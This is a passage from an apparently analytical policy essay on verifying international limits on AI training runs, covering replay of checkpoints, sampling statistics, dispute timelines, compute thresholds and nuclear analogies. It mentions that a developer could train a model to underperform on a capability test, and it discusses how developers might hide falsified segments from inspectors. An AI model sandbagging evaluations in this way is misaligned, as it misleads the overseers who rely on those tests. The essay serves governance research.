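| Rounding or a passing chip error | The segment fails once, then passes | Repeat the replay on other chips |
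| Wrong software version | Most segments from the same period fail | Replay them with the version in use at the time |
| Damaged checkpoint | Two neighbouring segments fail | Replay both as one long segment |
| Lost checkpoint | The replay cannot start, or has nothing to match | Start from the checkpoint before the gap and continue past it |
| False transcript | The segment keeps failing | No innocent explanation makes it pass |

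The test for a damaged checkpoint works because each checkpoint is the end of one segment and the start of the next. If only the stored copy is wrong, replaying the segment before it will not reproduce that copy, and replaying the segment after it will start from the wrong state. But a replay that starts one checkpoint earlier and runs through both segments should reach the correct later state. If the developer has swapped the training data in one of the segments, this longer replay will also fail.

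The same method limits the harm from lost files. If a single checkpoint is missing, one replay takes twice as long, but no essential evidence is lost as long as the training data survive. Any allowance for disk failures could therefore cover isolated losses but not a long gap in the checkpoints. If a file is damaged after the developer has committed to it, the damage is easy to recognise because the file no longer matches its hash.

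A developer might also run its chips carelessly on purpose, to hide false segments among many honest failures. The inspector should therefore count every failure across all of a developer's runs, even when a failure has a plausible explanation. If 1 in 1,000 replays fails for honest reasons, an honest developer would average three failures in 3,000 replays and would have ten or more in only about one in 900 such samples.

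### From a repeat to a referral

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The inspector could start with a request for clarification, then check the suspicious area more intensively, and then ask for more information than it would normally receive. In an extreme case it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. They do not attach deadlines or say who would decide each step. Combined with the lessons of the nuclear cases, the sequence for a failed replay might look like this:

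| Stage | Time limit | What ends the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat on other chips | 3 days | The segment passes |
| Larger sample | 30 days | No further lasting failures |
| Hearing of the developer | 14 days | An explanation that survives a test |
| Technical panel | 21 days | The panel finds an innocent cause |
| Political body | 7 days | A decision, or the deadline |

The total is 75 days, three times as long as the Iranian time limit. The delay does less harm than it would at a suspected secret site, because the developer has already committed to its transcript. But from the first failure, the developer should have to keep every checkpoint, software version and log from the run, even those it could normally delete.

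**Repeating the replay.** The second replay should use different chips of the same type, preferably from another batch, in case faulty hardware caused the first failure. A pass on the second replay should not always end the inquiry. If a false segment has only a 50 per cent chance of failing each replay, a rule that requires two failures catches it 25 per cent of the time. To keep a 95 per cent chance of finding one of 100 such segments among 10,000, the inspector would need about 1,180 initial replays instead of 590. A third replay after one failure and one pass would catch some of the segments this rule misses and so reduce the number of initial replays needed.

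A second random sample can help the inspector distinguish cheating from honest failure. Suppose the inspector initially believes that one developer in 100 has falsified 1 per cent of its segments. A sample of 300 segments would produce at least one failure for 95 per cent of these developers, but also for 26 per cent of honest ones. After a first failure, the probability that the developer has cheated is still only about 4 per cent. Suppose also that one in ten honest failures recurs when the check is repeated, for instance because a checkpoint is damaged. If the first failure recurs, the probability of cheating rises to about 24 per cent. If a second random sample of 300 also contains a failure that recurs, it rises to 91 per cent.

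The second sample therefore contributes the most, but it would take the 500-chip cluster nine months. To finish in 30 days, the parties would need about 4,500 chips or segments a tenth as long. They could store extra chips under joint seal or agree in advance to borrow them. The 91 per cent figure also holds only if honest failures are independent. One wrong software version could spoil two weeks of a 90-day run, which would affect about 47 of the 300 new segments. The developer therefore needs a chance to explain the failures before anyone draws a conclusion.

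**Hearing the developer.** North Korean officials offered explanations for months, and the IAEA found that none of them resolved the main inconsistencies. Explanations for a failed replay are easier to judge because the inspector can test most of them. If the developer blames an old software version, the inspector can rerun the segment with that version on the cluster and see whether it passes. The developer should have to support its explanation with logs that it hashed at the time of the run. Otherwise it could search for software and settings that make a false segment pass, then present them as a forgotten detail.

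**Convening a panel.** If no explanation accounts for the anomaly, someone has to examine more than the pass-or-fail result. Baker and colleagues suggest giving more people access to the developer's records in stages, starting with the developer's own relevant employees and including the inspector only if necessary. They also warn that even a few kilobytes of extra output could reveal an algorithm or some training data. A panel could have two experts from each side and a fifth whom the four choose together. It would report what it found about the segment and leave the governments to decide whether there was a violation. Any three members could adopt the report, so neither side could block it alone, and a minority could add its own view.

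**Referring the dispute.** The case should go to the political body automatically when the panel's time runs out. Under New START, Russia could stall by not turning up, so the time limit should keep running even if a party is absent. If the developer or its government refuses a repeat, withholds a file or misses a deadline, that should itself count as a breach, as it did for North Korea. The rule needs an exception for events outside the developer's control, such as a fire, with the burden of proof on the developer.

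During these 75 days, the inspector may worry that the developer is using a forbidden model. Switching off all 50,000 chips would cost about $2.4 million a day, or $180 million in total, nearly as much as the original run. That would be out of proportion to a single failed replay, when the developer is probably honest. Holding back only the disputed model's release would cost less, and the inspector could reserve a wider shutdown for a failure that persists in the second sample.

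In an agreement between two great powers, the political body may well fail to agree, so the treaty could specify in advance what happens then. An unexplained failure might entitle the other side to twice as many replays for the next year, and a refusal might entitle it to suspend an equivalent obligation of its own. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest partial penalties, so that a party cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. The inspected party would know the consequences of each step, and its rival could respond to a broken rule without abandoning the whole agreement.

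## Where training runs differ from missiles and nuclear material

A penalty imposed after a 75-day dispute is most useful if someone can still undo the violation. Missile inspectors could watch a crew destroy an extra missile, and South Africa could put the uranium from its bombs under safeguards. A developer that has trained a forbidden model has nothing comparable to hand over, and better sampling or replay would not change that. Other differences affect how fast inspectors must work, what limit they enforce, and whether the leading country would let them in.

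### Undoing a violation

If inspectors prove that a developer trained a forbidden model, the developer can delete the file while they watch, but it may have made copies, and nobody can search every disk in a country. A hash identifies only exact copies, and changing a single weight changes the hash while leaving the model working as before. Governments have met this problem in trade policy. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. Inspectors who detect a violation late may be unable to reverse it, even if they are certain it happened.

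Late detection can still deter, since a developer that expects a heavy penalty may not train the model. The number of chips also limits what a hidden copy can do. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations to produce one token, so a chip that runs at 10^14 operations a second produces about 50 tokens a second. Ten thousand such chips could produce the equivalent of 430,000 books a day, and 100 chips about 4,300. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but would have great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

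How much this helps depends on why someone wants the model. A government that wants millions of AI workers needs a large data centre, which inspectors can look for. But 100 chips are plenty for someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen or a plan for attacking a power grid.

The safest response is to detect violations before the model is finished. Daley considers an agreement under which developers must declare any run above a set size in advance, and may carry it out only under monitoring. An inspector who finds an undeclared run on its tenth day has found a violation while the developer has only a partly trained model. To catch violations of rules about what happens inside a declared run this early, the inspector would have to replay segments during the run. This gives up some of the freedom that commitments offer over when to check, but a check made a year later could only establish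 the facts, not stop anyone from using the model.

### How fast inspectors would have to work

The IAEA's goal of detecting diverted plutonium within one month is based on the time a state would still need to turn it into a weapon. A developer can use a model within hours of the last training step, so inspectors have to detect a violation before training ends.

A 75-day dispute procedure could finish before the end of a 90-day training run only if a replay failed by day 15, even if the run broke the rules from the first day. If the developer adds forbidden data in the last month, the procedure cannot finish before the run ends. Shavit's chip sampling is meant to catch a run within 30 days of its end, which is always too late by this standard.

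Inspectors also have less time as developers buy more chips. The 100,000 untraced chips in an earlier example could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, and a million could do so in three. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because building another reactor does not reduce the time a country needs to turn plutonium oxide into metal.

An agreement could make developers hold a model back until inspectors have finished. That would be expensive in 2026, when the leading developers replace their best models every few months. A 75-day hold would take up about 40 per cent of a six-month product cycle. The inspector could shorten the hold with a larger trusted cluster, but would need about 19,000 chips to complete 295 replays of the example run within a week. If the inspector spread the replays over the 90 days of the run, about 1,500 chips would be enough. The developer would then have to file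 its commitments every day, as the Westinghouse plant did with its mailbox entries, and each day's draw would cover the segments it had just filed. When training ended, only the last few days' work would remain to be checked.

The rules may also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's inspection protocols from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The Additional Protocol took six years to agree after the Gulf War, long enough for three to twelve such cycles.

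Some nuclear rules changed faster, however. Baker found that the IAEA's members could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while wider access needed ratification in each country and took years longer. Negotiators of an AI agreement could divide the rules the same way. The treaty would establish the right to receive commitments, draw segments and replay them, and a technical body would set the tolerance, the checkpoint interval and the tests. In an agreement between two rivals, though, both would have to agree to any change, so either could keep an outdated rule by refusing to discuss it.

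### A limit that covers less each year

Nuclear material accounting relies on the fact that only two isotopes of two elements are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, as Panda explains in a paper for a February 2026 roundtable, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA could therefore work out largely in advance how much material would be significant. Panda considers it much harder to work out how much computation would be significant, because a model's danger also depends on its data quality, training methods and system design.

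These other factors improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. If C₀ is the computation that a certain capability requires when the agreement begins, and the requirement halves every h years, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose C₀ is 10^26 operations and the parties set their limit there. The effect after three years depends heavily on the halving time. The last column uses Shavit's staffing estimate for a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, which gave 23 inspectors for runs of 10^26:

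| Halving time | Computation needed after three years | Inspectors needed to catch such runs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 66 |
| 12 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 186 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1,480 |

A developer could therefore train the model that the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit. The same trend makes compute accounting less useful. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, declared uses left about 6 × 10^25 operations unexplained, which was too few for a run of 10^26. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 12 months, that would be enough to train an equally capable model within a year.

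Developers can also produce a capable model from a final run well below the limit. Ansari lists several ways to do this, including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

Ansari reports that the computation used in leading training runs has grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. A fixed limit therefore catches more ordinary commercial runs each year, which gives companies and regulators a reason to raise it. But dangerous runs may be getting smaller, in which case regulators would have to lower the limit to keep covering the same capabilities. The European Union's AI Act allows changes to its threshold but contains no formula for making them.

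Baker would ideally update the threshold so that high-risk development stays covered as algorithms improve. The agreement could halve the threshold every year unless both sides decide otherwise. If the compute needed for a given capability actually halved every eight months, the threshold would be 2.8 times too high after three years, compared with 23 times for a fixed threshold. However, each reduction would bring more companies under inspection.

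Scher and colleagues also propose restricting dangerous AI research, including research that makes training more efficient. But a few people with a modest number of chips can do much of that research, so inspectors would find it harder to check than large training runs.

The nuclear benchmark is disputed too. The Natural Resources Defense Council argues that the IAEA's significant quantities are eight times too high, yet inspectors have planned their work around them, so an imperfect number can still support a sampling plan. But an eightfold error in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly eightfold, while the error in a fixed compute limit grows every year.

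### Judging what a model can do

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* contrasts the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds a cluster at work has to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that some earlier inspection procedures never needed such judgments. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its objection on the same fact, that AI is a general-purpose technology.

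Even a perfect sensor-based classifier would show an inspector only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was permitted, because a permitted model and a forbidden one can have the same code, chips and power use. The classifiers Ansari cites recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten kinds of model, when the data-centre operator was cooperating.

Sarin is an extreme comparison, though. Nuclear and chemical inspectors spend much of their time at dual-use plants, and Baker lists dual use as a similarity between the nuclear and AI cases. Inspectors cope because negotiators turned the question of purpose into something measurable, such as the percentage of uranium-235 or the tonnes of a listed chemical.

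Negotiators can base some AI rules on measurable quantities, such as the number of operations in a run or the share of steps that use reinforcement learning. Baker also gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain score on an objective test of cyberattack ability. Such a score is a weaker measure than an enrichment level. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes general certification difficult. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. And finding software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers, so a low ceiling on the score would ban a product that many companies want.

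It would therefore help if inspectors reported only facts, such as whether a segment of the training run reproduces and what the model scored on the agreed tests, and a political body decided whether the model's capability was acceptable. If inspectors had to decide that themselves, disagreements about the dangers of AI would become disputes about the inspectors' honesty.

### Why the leader might refuse

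Washington and Moscow accepted inspections when they had roughly equal arsenals and neither could protect itself from the other's missiles. Daley warns that AI may offer no such basis for restraint. If a large enough lead gives a country a lasting and decisive advantage, a warning system weakens that advantage. The leader would then have no incentive to join, though the country behind might welcome monitoring.

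The leader might refuse monitoring even if it is not certain of winning. Suppose it gains 1 from monitoring if its lead would have been temporary anyway, because it avoids nasty surprises later, and loses 10 if the lead would have become permanent. Monitoring then benefits the leader only if it puts the chance of a permanent lead below 1 in 11. An official who expects AI systems to speed up AI research, and so to extend the lead on their own, might easily put that chance higher.

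The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, which gives some reason to doubt that leads last. Officials often draw the comparison with 1945, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the brief monopoly among the episodes they might learn from. Panda's roundtable paper adds that the monopoly's end was hard to recognise. American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test, but analysts disagreed about whether a bomb had produced them, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had one. An AI breakthrough might be even less obvious from outside. A leader could therefore lose its position without knowing it, which is a good reason to want reciprocal warning.

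Daley therefore discusses a weaker agreement than a limit on AI, in which both countries would keep developing it but tell each other about their largest training runs. Such an agreement is plausible if both expect the competition to continue, neither thinks a small lead will become a monopoly, and a panicked effort to catch up would do more harm than secrecy does good. Daley assumes these conditions without arguing for them, since verification cannot create a common interest where none exists.

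Nuclear inspection also depended less on parity than the missile treaties suggest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, but most of the world accepted it because it was a trade. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda thinks a similar bargain for AI would be very hard to construct between the countries that have advanced systems, those that nearly do and those that do not. It would also not settle the matter between the two leading powers.

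The weaker side sometimes refuses inspections too. The American ambassador thought Khrushchev resisted them partly to hide Soviet weakness. A country that has fallen behind in AI might likewise want to hide from its rival how far behind it is.

Baker also points out that governments negotiated nuclear verification after everyone had seen what the bomb could do. In 2023, Baker considered some AI risks more speculative and expected states to be less willing to pay for costly checks until they took those risks more seriously.

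### Staff and owners

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields with few better-paid alternatives, but AI companies would try to hire away inspectors of training runs. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years' service.

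Higher pay could solve much of the recruitment problem. Paying the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate $500,000 each would cost $116 million a year, about half the price of the single $216 million run in the earlier examples. Many would not need to be leading engineers, because reading a serial number or guarding a cluster takes ordinary technical skill. It may be harder to persuade governments to let an international body pay several times what other inspectorates pay. Higher pay would also not remove the conflict of interest for inspectors who expect their next job to be at a company they inspect.

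The inspected parties also differ. States have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, as Panda points out, while private companies design, make and operate most AI chips. The roundtable participants thought that the American government could not manage AI through centralised secrecy or direct control, as it had managed the bomb. They saw heavy investment as one similarity, with less than $50 billion spent on the Manhattan Project and more than $400 billion on AI data centres, but noted that the private sector funds most AI research.

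Inspectors have dealt with private ownership before, since the Westinghouse fuel plant and the chemical industry's factories were also private. In both cases a government had promised access to the companies' sites and had the legal power to provide it. Daley's scheme works the same way. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering, and a jointly governed secretariat would check those records.

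That domestic foundation is mostly missing. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies to report their own computation and had no independent technical way to check the figures. The American reporting rule of 2023 showed that such reports were practical to administer, but an order revoked it in January 2025. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. A government that cannot check its own companies' figures can hardly vouch for them to a rival. But a country may hesitate to burden its companies without some assurance that its rival will do the same, so domestic and international efforts may have to proceed together.

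### Where AI is the easier case

Inspectors of training runs would have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. A laboratory uses up part of a plutonium sample in analysing it, and two laboratories never measure exactly the same material. Two clusters, however, can replay the same segment of a training run from identical files, and a third can repeat the work if the results differ. In a serious dispute, the parties could repeat it ten times, although every extra copy of a checkpoint increases the risk of theft.

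Commitments are also exact. When a plant declares a closing stock of 585 kg of plutonium, the figure is an estimate, and its operator can later attribute a discrepancy to measurement error. A hash lets inspectors check whether a file is exactly the one the developer committed to. This prevents disputes over what was declared and when, which were common under older agreements. Inspectors still can't confirm from the hash that the declaration is true, because that takes a replay of the training, which needs a tolerance for rounding errors.

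Training leaves no equivalent of the uranium dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces, but a large data centre is hard to hide while it operates. Daley notes that data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, and that once inspectors had identified a data centre, an agreement could require its owner to produce logs. According to Ansari, infrared images taken from a distance can also reveal the heat of undeclared data centres. These advantages disappear for small sites and would shrink if developers learned to spread a run efficiently among many buildings.

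Another advantage is that chips come from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could count most new chips at the factory. Baker notes that uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread much more widely. Ansari warns that chip supply is becoming less concentrated, while the chip features most useful for a treaty are still years from widespread use. By then, there might be factories outside the agreement. This is a reason to start the register of chips early, which is possible because it requires no new hardware.

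### Optimists and sceptics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for many purposes, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such analogies are steering AI policy off course. Writers on verification disagree less than that might suggest, because they are often answering different questions.

Baker is the most hopeful, and bases this "qualified optimism" partly on the nuclear record. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states, and none is known to have obtained them while still a member. Baker concludes that preparation could reduce states' objections, including secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, to a level that governments have managed before. Researchers would have to make hardware inspections secure and affordable,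 and governments would have to set up an incomplete first system that they could easily strengthen.

There is good historical precedent for starting with an incomplete system. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, then covered all declared nuclear plants, and only in the 1990s extended to searching for secret ones. The agency now makes unannounced visits that governments would originally have regarded as violations of their sovereignty.

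A list of objections drawn from nuclear negotiations will tend to miss problems that nuclear negotiators never had. Baker anticipates part of this criticism and replies that the technical problems of AI verification mostly concern privacy and efficiency, which the preparations would address. But more private or more efficient inspection would not solve the problems of copying and falling compute requirements. Baker's conclusion is persuasive for training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, but it covers only such training, and this limit matters more as capable models need fewer chips.

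Panda is more sceptical of the comparison as a whole. Panda and McKeon call the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "troubled", but they think nuclear experience offers useful guidance on verification, mostly on how to turn technical work into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. That is compatible with Baker's view of the techniques, although Panda puts more weight on the political obstacles. Most of the roundtable's participants also doubted that anyone could build a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and several preferred to start with small agreements and regular meetings of experts.

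Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms-control research helps in thinking about what an inspector can observe, what sensitive information a visit exposes and how much doubt a government can accept. It does not show that the United States and China have the interest in restraint that Washington and Moscow eventually found. This distinction seems the most useful one, because the sampling formulas and dispute procedures can apply to training runs even if the strategic situation is different.

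Andersson Sundén and colleagues set politics aside and ask what kind of inspectorate a treaty would need. In their data, two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. They propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW in structure and dealings with industry, rather than expanding the IAEA's role. The data support this for a treaty with many members, but for an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, they point towards each side inspecting the other.

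Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, avoids the general argument by examining 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The agency compares what the state reports, what inspectors find and what other sources contain, and reaches a conclusion roughly once a year. Krawec asked of each tool how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether it would need several countries, who would want it and how soon it could start, and discusses three in detail:

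| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers and other public material | A public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's obligations | Extra reporting by developers on incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

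The database rates highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The hardware list rates low because no existing authority could demand it. But declaration and sampling begin with a compulsory list, and a public database can at most suggest that something is missing from that list. Krawec's results therefore support starting with public information, but they do not show that it could replace an agreement.

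Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published the newest contribution, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They discuss three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. They expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more research and testing, and that public authorities and companies will need to be involved. They also examine how to turn a general aim for AI into a specific claim that someone can check. Washington and Beijing have not reached that stage, since their September announcements contained no limit on training and no definition of an incident.
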